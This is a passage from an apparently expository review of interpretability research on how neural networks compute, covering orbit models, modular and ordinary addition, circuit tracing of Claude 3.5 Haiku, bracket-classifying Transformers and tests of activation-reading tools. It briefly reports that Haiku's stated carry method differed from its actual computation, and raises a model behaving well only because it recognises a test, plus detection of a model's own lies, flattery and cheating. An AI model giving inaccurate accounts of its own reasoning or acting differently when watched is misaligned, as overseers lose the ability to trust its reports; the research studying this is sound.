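The readout predicted the force much better from the network's activations than from the positions alone, so the network had already computed much of what was needed to find the force. Fine-tuning then damaged this information. Among the neurons it changed most, the best correlations with the planet's speed and its distance from the sun fell by about 0.15, while those with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data. Every orbit in our solar system has the same sun, whereas the masses of the stars in the original training data varied tenfold.

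The comparison probably overstates the damage somewhat. The researchers chose the readout's layer by its results on the same 50 test sets, which favours the readout. If the readout learned from the varied training data, as it did in the paper's experiments with fluids, then part of the gap comes from better data rather than from leaving the network unchanged. Symbolic regression on the readout gave a 1/r² term plus a leftover term in r and m₂. This is much closer to Newton's law than a cosine of a cosine, but it is not the product m₁m₂/r².

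Narrow data also can't explain all of the original results. Vafa and colleagues used thousands of different solar systems for the symbolic regression, and the 100 small data sets for the probe came from varied systems too.

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted the next state badly, and a linear readout of the energy was off by about 140%. After fine-tuning, the error was 18%. The networks had learned the energy during the test, so a good result after fine-tuning would have been no evidence of what they knew before.

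Vafa and colleagues would accept part of this objection. They say they study how a model learns, not what its fixed activations contain, because several different descriptions of the state can be read out of the same network, and the readout doesn't show which one the network uses. Their result is directly relevant to someone who plans to fine-tune an orbit model on a new physics problem, whatever happens inside the network. But it is much weaker evidence about the rule the Transformer followed when it predicted orbits, since fine-tuning may have erased the information about force before anyone looked for it.

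An intervention could test that rule without fine-tuning. If the network uses the force that the readout finds, increasing the network's internal value for that force should bend the predicted path towards the sun by the amount Newton's law requires. If the network only continues an ellipse, the predicted path should not change.

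## How models add numbers

Researchers have used interventions of this kind on networks that add. The simplest are small networks that add modulo some number, which means that the count goes back to zero when it reaches that number. Hours on a clock add up modulo 12. For example, eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock, so 6 + 8 = 2.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the model eventually got nearly all the others right. They then used its weights and activations to work out how it added the numbers.

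The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, and represents that angle by its cosine and sine. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so adding 113 to a number brings the point back to the same place. The network combines the two numbers using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

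cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a clock face with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The cosine of the combined angle is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and its sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, where 2 is on the clock. The answer 2 scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

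With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong ones. For k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by adding the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Performance improved slightly when they instead removed all the other frequencies. This is strong evidence that the network depends on these five frequencies and on little else.

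Internal measurements also showed that the network started learning to add earlier than a tester would have concluded from its accuracy alone. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the training data, then rose steeply to nearly 100%. The trigonometric procedure had been forming gradually before this rise, which came when training removed the answers that the network had memorised earlier.

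### The same answers from a different procedure

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer Transformer used the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. A version with constant attention, which doesn't depend on the input, learned a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

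The Pizza also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. The score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The table shows the scores for the right answer to four sums that all equal 2 on a clock face.

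| Sum | Angles | Clock's score | Pizza's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 240° and 180° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 330° and 90° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails on 10 + 4 because the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, because 59 is odd. The extra factor is then never zero, and the right answer always has the highest score. In their ideal form, the Clock and the Pizza therefore compute the same function and differ only at Marr's algorithmic level, so checking whether a model's answers are correct cannot show which one it uses.

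Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the Pizza from the Clock. For the first, they calculated how a small change in the network's vector for each of the two numbers would affect an answer's score. The Pizza uses only the average of the two vectors, so a change in either has the same effect. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the standard one.

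The other measurement divides how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, a − b, by how much it varies among all pairs. In the Pizza algorithm, the difference has a large effect on the score, so this ratio should be low. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 in the standard network. The measurement uses only the network's output scores, which determine its probabilities, so a behavioural test could in principle detect the same pattern if the tester had a reason to sort the sums by a − b.

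A formula can also fit quite well when the network uses another procedure. Zhong and colleagues altered the constant-attention network to keep only one of its circles. The Pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for 75%. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have taken 75% as fair support for it.

Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others did not arrange the numbers in a circle. *Assign and Add* (2026) again found the expected waves in the neurons of a small Transformer that adds modulo a number. This confirms that such networks often use periodic representations. But the waves alone don't show which procedure a network uses, because both the Clock and the Pizza start from them.

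### Heuristics and helices in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Llama 3 8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching, which meant replacing one component's activations with its activations on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, had the largest effect. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers.

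Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose that another raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third those of numbers between 140 and 165. None of the three alone determines the answer to 226 − 68, but 158 is the only number whose score they all raise.

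Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these. A neuron counted as a given type if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with those the type predicted. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the process differently, although two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, were the same. They found that the activations for a number combine a line, which tracks its size, with circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit. The line and circles together form a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating it, as in the Clock.

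To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the ones the helix formula predicts for the right number. This raised the right answer's score by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 when they used the right number's real activations and 3.1 when they used a formula made of powers of the number. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

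This is good evidence that GPT-J uses a helix to represent the numbers it adds, but it does not show how GPT-J adds them. Kantamneni and Tegmark's main argument that all three models use the Clock is that the activations at the end of the prompt fit the helix for a + b. But the Pizza also produces a point at the angle for a + b, so finding that point doesn't show which procedure produced it.

The heuristic and helix accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that favours results ending in 5 could be reading the circle with period 10, and one that favours results between 150 and 180 could be reading the line. The helix would then describe how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics would describe what individual neurons do with them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports this with 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that use periodic signals like these to compute a sum. But when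 the researchers changed the signals to steer the model to a different answer, they had to make the change ten times larger, so other parts of the model probably also contribute to the answer.

The accounts still conflict over whether models add mainly by a single general procedure. GPT-J got only 80.5% of sums of numbers below 100 right, while an exact Clock would get them all. GPT-J's errors could come from a noisy Clock or from gaps in a set of heuristics. The helix is also only part of how the model represents a number. For multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, and solving a simple equation, the helix preserved less of the useful information than a standard statistical summary of the activations did.

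### Tracing 36 + 59

The best-known example of a model describing a different procedure from the one it used comes from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out a method for following the steps behind a single answer, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The method has five steps:

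1. Train a replacement for the model's MLP layers. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the replacement uses up to 30 million units called features. Its training rewards it for reproducing the layers' outputs with few features active at once.
2. Fit the replacement to one prompt. The researchers add its remaining errors back as fixed terms and copy the original model's attention patterns, so that both give exactly the same output.
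3. Trace the answer backwards. With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones, and each contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight.
4. Remove the least important features, then label and group the rest by hand.
5. Change groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as predicted.

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses several paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "a sum near 92". Another finds the last digit, using a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and leads to "a sum ending in 5". A third has intermediate precision. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

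Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs features that respond to particular pairs of digits. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. Suppose one feature responded directly to every pair of numbers that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The weighted sums for these two pairs have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same numbers appear in the same positions. The feature would therefore also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although neither adds up to 5. An intermediate step that recognises particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, avoids this problem.

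To check the paths, the researchers set the activity of groups of features to the negative of its original value. Doing this to the features for "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. Doing it to the features for the rough size of either number suppressed the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate.

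The changes in the answer are harder to interpret. Without "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, without "ends in 9" it should have answered 92, as if it had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. The explanation of the last-digit path is therefore incomplete.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that do not look like sums. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This suggests that Haiku reuses the same method for finding last digits in different kinds of text. Some arithmetic components are less general. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Mamidanna and colleagues found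 a set of attention connections that works for bare sums but fails on word problems and code.

Haiku's features partly fit both earlier accounts. Many resemble Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, and some resemble neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark described using waves. Others, such as those for sums that start with 9, do not fit a wave description.

### The explanation Haiku gave

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as for the bare sum. They suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a different process.

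Carrying the one gives the right answer to every sum, so Haiku's answer would have matched its stated rule in the check Beger and colleagues used for grid puzzles.

Haiku's explanation was partly right, because the model did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The researchers found no carry, but this is weaker evidence than the paths they did find, because their tracing leaves part of the computation unexplained. Other models may represent carries. *Close enough?* (2026) cites Wen and colleagues, who traced errors in long additions to noise in an internal carry signal, which makes a digit wrong by one. The paper also cites Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. These circuits are closer to the school method than Haiku's estimate of 92.

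More recent tests of models' explanations are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answers to altered questions. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some explanations were still misleading. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's explanation of its answer to a driving dilemma did not hold when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models tried to edit an input so that their own answer would change. Their success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

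These tests measure how well an explanation predicts a model's answers. Haiku's explanation would score very well, because following it gives the correct answer to any sum and Haiku usually gets small sums right. A stated rule can therefore predict a model's answers well and still be poor evidence of how the model computes them.

### How much the tracing captures

A traced path runs through the replacement, which may compute the same result differently from the original model. For Haiku, the largest replacement had a normalised error of 21.7% in reproducing the layers' outputs. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a replacement for a small 18-layer model on its own, without the correction terms. Its most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict. When they made the same change to a replacement and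 the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers. The interventions on 36 + 59 are therefore much more important evidence than the traced graph alone.

The method also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it cannot explain why a model attends to one part of a text rather than another. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that Haiku copied the letter of the right option, but not how it identified the right option.

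Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The account of 36 + 59 is good evidence that Haiku can add in this way, but not that it solves most problems by steps this easy to describe. *Arithmetic in the Wild* also gives evidence that several computations contribute to a single sum, though in Llama rather than Haiku.

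Feature labels are unusually easy to check for addition, because the researchers could plot each feature's activity across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had earlier labelled features from examples of ordinary text and made several mistakes, such as taking a feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) proposes having language models label features, which would save a lot of work. But automatic labels could contain the same kind of mistake, and for most language tasks researchers cannot plot every possible input to find it.

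## Balanced brackets and attention patterns

The tracing of 36 + 59 explained an answer that researchers had already seen. Using internal measurements to predict a model's answers to untried inputs is harder. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with small Transformers that classify strings of brackets. They used each network's attention on in-distribution strings to predict which rule it would follow on out-of-distribution ones.

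### Counting and nesting

Brackets are properly nested if every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later in the string, as in "(())". For a string of n brackets, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j. The counting rule accepts the string if

o(n) = c(n)

The nesting rule, which is the intended rule here, also requires

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

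The table applies both rules to short strings, along with a first-symbol rule that accepts any string starting with an opening bracket.

| String | o(j) − c(j) after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | accept |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | reject | reject | accept |
| ))() | −1, −2, −1, −2 | reject | reject | reject |
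|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject | accept |
| )(() | −1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | reject | reject |

The training data contained only strings like the first three. Half were properly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the counting rule and the nesting rule always gave the same answer. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings like the last two, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't properly nested. A network's score on this test is the percentage of strings it rejects, so the nesting rule scores 100% and the counting rule 0%.

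### 270 networks

Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also varied the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. They trained 15 networks for each of the 18 combinations, 270 in total, and every network classified at least 99% of in-distribution strings correctly.

On the out-of-distribution test, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule does, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28 networks, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three of them rejected every string. Many networks, especially those with three layers, scored between these two groups, although Li and colleagues describe the networks as clustering around systematic rules.

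A further 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, scored about 55% and gave nearly identical answers to individual strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket, and about 55% of the test strings began with a closing one. They could not have been using this rule alone on in-distribution strings, because it accepts about half of the strings that should be rejected and would score only about 75%.

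Li and colleagues suggest that the rule comes from a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that was useful early in training but that the network later learned to suppress only on in-distribution data. Weight decay tends to remove parts of a network that are no longer useful, which would explain why no one-layer network trained with it ended up in this group. Many other one-layer networks also seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase during training.

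A single rule would explain the answers just as well. The network could accept a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. This is the nesting rule with the condition o(j) ≥ c(j) checked only at j = 1. It gives the right answer to every in-distribution string. In the out-of-distribution test, the numbers are always equal, so the rule's answer depends only on the first bracket. A network that followed this rule throughout would have nothing to suppress.

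### Heads that track violations

An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a weight, and the weights add up to 1. These networks produce their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues looked at the weights each head assigns from that marker. They call position j a violation if o(j) < c(j). In the string "()))", the third and fourth brackets are violations.

A head tracks violations on a string if one cut-off separates its attention weights on violations from its weights on the other brackets. The weights below are invented. The rest of each head's attention goes to the markers at the start and end of the string.

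| Head | ( | ) | ) | ) | Tracks violations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | yes, with more weight on them |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | yes, with less weight on them |
| C | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | no |

Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. All such strings in the in-distribution data have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could reject them by counting, without locating the violations. If a head still separates the violations from the other brackets, this suggests that the network represents nesting.

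Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always put more weight on violations. Sign-matching heads put more weight on violations if the whole string has more closing than opening brackets, and on the other positions otherwise. Among the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings. Only 68% of all the networks that rejected more than half had a hierarchical head, so some networks followed the nesting rule without a detectable one.

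Li and colleagues also compared three ways of predicting whether a network belongs to the nesting cluster. They scored each by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random nesting network above a random network of another kind. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. In one test, they fitted the predictors on 150 networks chosen at random and tested them on the other 120. In a harder test, they held out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay.

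| Information used | Random networks held out | Whole combination held out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings predicted the rule best when similar networks were available for comparison, but they were almost useless for a new combination of settings. The attention heads were still informative in that case, and they also helped to distinguish networks with the same depth and weight decay. Wherever such networks varied widely, the median score of those without a hierarchical head was no higher than the bottom quartile of those with one.

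The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, are calculated without using the positions of the violations, yet they predicted the rule slightly better than the heads did. Predicting the rule therefore did not require understanding the heads. However, the general predictor had to be trained on networks whose out-of-distribution answers were already known, while the interpretation of the heads suggests a prediction without such examples.

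### Question-forming networks

Li and colleagues tried the same approach on 79 networks that turn statements into questions. The networks had perfect in-distribution accuracy and differed essentially only in their random seeds. The researchers looked for a head that, in at least 80% of in-distribution examples, puts more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary just before the question begins.

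Such a head appeared in 59 of the 79 networks. The published precision and recall imply that about 45 of these 59 networks (76%) mostly followed the hierarchical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without such a head (40%). Despite this difference, knowing which networks have the head improves predictions only slightly. Someone who predicted the hierarchical rule for all 79 networks would be correct for about 53, while someone who predicted it only for networks with such a head would be correct for about 57.

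It is also unclear what these heads respond to. In the in-distribution examples, the main auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would show the same pattern. The attention pattern, like the networks' answers, is therefore consistent with either rule.

### Disabling the heads

Ablation means disabling part of a network to see how its output changes. Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns in the bracket networks by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. A network that relies on tracking violations to reject badly nested strings should reject fewer of those strings after the ablation.

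Networks with violation-detecting heads did reject fewer sequences, but networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, even though these heads were just as strongly associated with the nesting rule. The sign-matching heads therefore appear to suppress that rule. The pattern was the same when the researchers ablated one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern. In the question-forming networks, ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed the average out-of-distribution score by less than one percentage point.

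Sign-matching heads might do harm because every out-of-distribution test string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On such a string, these heads put less weight on violations, which are the only reason to reject it. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on out-of-distribution data.

But for this comparison, the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on out-of-distribution strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on in-distribution strings favoured violations on out-of-distribution ones. When the researchers classified heads by their in-distribution behaviour instead, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The heads used for prediction therefore mostly seem to support the rule, and the reversal applies to a group that nobody could identify reliably from in-distribution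 data alone.

The same ablation reduced in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on the two kinds of data had a correlation of just 0.24. A researcher who tested only in-distribution strings could have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter. The weak correlation is less surprising when nearly all the in-distribution accuracy losses are small, but the result is still a reason not to dismiss a proposed mechanism just because ablation has little effect on in-distribution data.

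Li and colleagues suspect that the networks have backup circuits that work on in-distribution data but are unreliable elsewhere. Counting could be such a backup, because it doesn't need selective attention. The network could average over all the brackets, with +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, and the result would be zero exactly when the numbers are equal. A network that fell back on counting would still get every in-distribution string right but would accept every badly nested one. Ahuja and colleagues found two rules inside a single question-forming network, so a counting backup is plausible for the networks that got worse after ablation, but it cannot explain the ones that improved.

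### Prediction without a causal explanation

Researchers often require an explanation of a network to be causally faithful, meaning that it describes the parts that produce the output, and they test this with interventions. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea that interventions are the only basis for explaining a model's behaviour. In the later paper, Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on unseen data is worthwhile even without a causal explanation. An engineer who is warned of the conditions in which an instrument may fail can use it safely, and similar warnings would be useful for language models.

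Li and colleagues point out that other sciences rely on correlations too. Geneticists have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers without first establishing a mechanism. Interventions can also mislead. Editing genes with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, so the cells that survive are more likely to have a defective p53 response. Disabling an attention head might similarly disturb unrelated processes. Li and colleagues call their position instrumentalist, after the philosophical view that scientific theories are tools for predicting observations and need not accurately describe what can't be observed.

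The main weakness of this position is that a correlation may not hold when conditions change. Training settings predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.95, but this fell to 0.54 when the researchers tested a new combination. The heads predicted the rule better, but their AUROC also fell, and unless we know why a pattern goes with a rule, it is hard to say which other changes would break the connection. A correlation is also a poor guide to changing a model. Strengthening the sign-matching heads to make a network follow the nesting rule would probably have the opposite effect.

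Researchers did not need the prediction for these networks, because running them on the disambiguating strings shows which rule they follow. Prediction from internal measurements is valuable when researchers cannot produce or anticipate the new inputs. But Li and colleagues chose to look for signs of nesting because they already knew how the out-of-distribution strings would differ. They have shown that in-distribution attention contains information about out-of-distribution behaviour, but not that someone could find the relevant pattern without knowing which rules to compare.

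The method would be hard to apply to large models for other reasons. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger networks and interpretable patterns to be harder to find outside artificial tasks. They also needed many comparable networks to establish the correlation, but researchers usually have only one training run of a large model.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

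Researchers can compare many answers from one model instead of comparing hundreds of networks. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted when Llama 3 8B would give a wrong answer. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts with an account of how the model solves a task, then uses interventions to find where the model represents the important intermediate step.

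One task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the first of the two names. The intermediate step is to work out whether the answer is the name that comes first or second. To check a new sentence, the researchers copy the model's internal value for this step into its processing of other sentences that it got right. If the copied value means "first", the model should answer those sentences with the name that comes first. The more often this happens, the more likely the model's answer to the new sentence is to be correct.

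The table compares this with two other methods, again by AUROC. One uses the model's probability for its answer as a measure of confidence. The other trains a readout on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The price task is to decide whether an item's price lies between two amounts, and the altered version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign.

| Method | Prices, dollars | Prices, lira | Names, usual | Names, another language |
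|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Readout at the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The readout did best on ordinary prices but lost most of its predictive value when only the currency sign changed. Across five tasks with two changes each, counterfactual simulation worked best in eight of ten cases. Huang and colleagues argue that a feature can be a reliable signal only if the model uses it to produce the answer. But a causal role isn't enough. Some early-layer activations strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether or not its final answer is right.

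These results support causal explanations more than the bracket results do, but the two studies are compatible because Li and colleagues predicted which networks would follow a rule, while Huang and colleagues predicted which answers from one network would be right. Ablating sign-matching heads changes the answers, so these heads also have a causal effect, but they push the network away from the rule they are associated with.

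Counterfactual simulation requires a good account of the task in advance. For MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Huang and colleagues could use only the multiple-choice format that the questions share. On unaltered MMLU questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor (0.810) than counterfactual simulation (0.785).

### Internal tools on ordinary conversations

For most conversations, nobody has such an account. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help in these cases. Their automated system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompt to discover what causes it.

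In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum, which multiplies a random fraction by a number called "max", rounds down, and adds a number called "min". The call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but 26 of Gemma's 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. When the system renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained this mistake. Gemma's original answers were evidently based on the names rather than the arithmetic.

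The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. Another model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools:

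- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features with short labels.

The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
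|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool than without one. The tools changed the predictions, but new mistakes offset the improvements. In one conversation, Gemma chose the Twitch channel "xqc" because that name appeared in the prompt as a default setting for a different function. The natural-language autoencoder described the activations in terms of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

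The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were mostly visible in the conversation already. The connection between them was missing. For the natural-language autoencoder, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims.

The predictors could read activations but not change them, because an intervention would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result therefore does not count against Huang and colleagues' method, which depends on interventions. The test also favours behavioural methods, because it checks every claim by editing the prompt. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the study, suggests that internal tools may be more useful when no suitable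 edit is available. For example, a model might avoid causing harm only because it recognises that it is being tested, and researchers may be unable to build a more realistic test for comparison.

CHIVE does not test that possibility, and the tools' failure on simple cases gives little reason for confidence on harder ones. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence until the tools do better on cases researchers can check.

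A model might still have access to information about itself that these tools miss. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, but Llama 3.1 8B did just as well after training on the same data about Qwen. By contrast, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that a larger Qwen model, trained to answer general questions about its own behaviour, did better than two other models trained on the same data. On tests unlike the training data, such as detecting its own lies, flattery and cheating, its average AUROC was 0.907, compared with at most 0.684 for the other two.

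## Grammar inside trained language models

Attention patterns in small bracket networks partly predicted how those networks would treat new strings. In full-sized language models, researchers have often looked for grammar with classifiers that decode sentence structure from the activations. If these classifiers find the rule a model uses, their success should predict how well the model handles grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

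### Reading sentence structure from activations

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The child near the trees has studied", "child" links directly to "studied", while "trees" connects to the verb only through "child". In the tree, "child" is therefore one link from the verb and "trees" is two, although "trees" is closer to the verb in the sentence.

The main classifier predicts these distances. For words i and j with activations hᵢ and hⱼ,

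distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where B is a matrix of weights that the researchers fitted to about 40,000 parsed sentences. They then joined up the words of each new sentence using the links with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of correct links, so finding four of the six links in the example gives 67%.

Next came a regression with one data point per model:

y = β₀ + β₁x + ε

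Here y is the share of BLiMP minimal pairs the model gets right, x is the classifier's score on the grammatical sentences in those pairs, and ε is the part of y that x does not explain. The estimate of β₁ was 0.133, so a classifier score ten points higher on the links went with a model score 1.3 points higher on the pairs. This slope did not differ significantly from zero. Two other classifiers did no better. For subject–verb agreement, where the link between subject and verb ought to matter most, the main classifier's slope was slightly negative.

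A positive slope would also have needed a control, because some models may have richer activations, which would help both with training any classifier and with minimal pairs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on a non-syntactic property, the distance between two words of the same part of speech in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. This control predicted the models' scores on irregular verb forms, a grammatical task.

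They use that result to discount their one positive finding, that two of the syntax classifiers predicted scores on pairs such as "himself" and "herself". The result is a reason for caution, but the control does not explain the finding, because adding it to the regression for those pairs left the slopes almost unchanged (0.165 became 0.168 for the main classifier).

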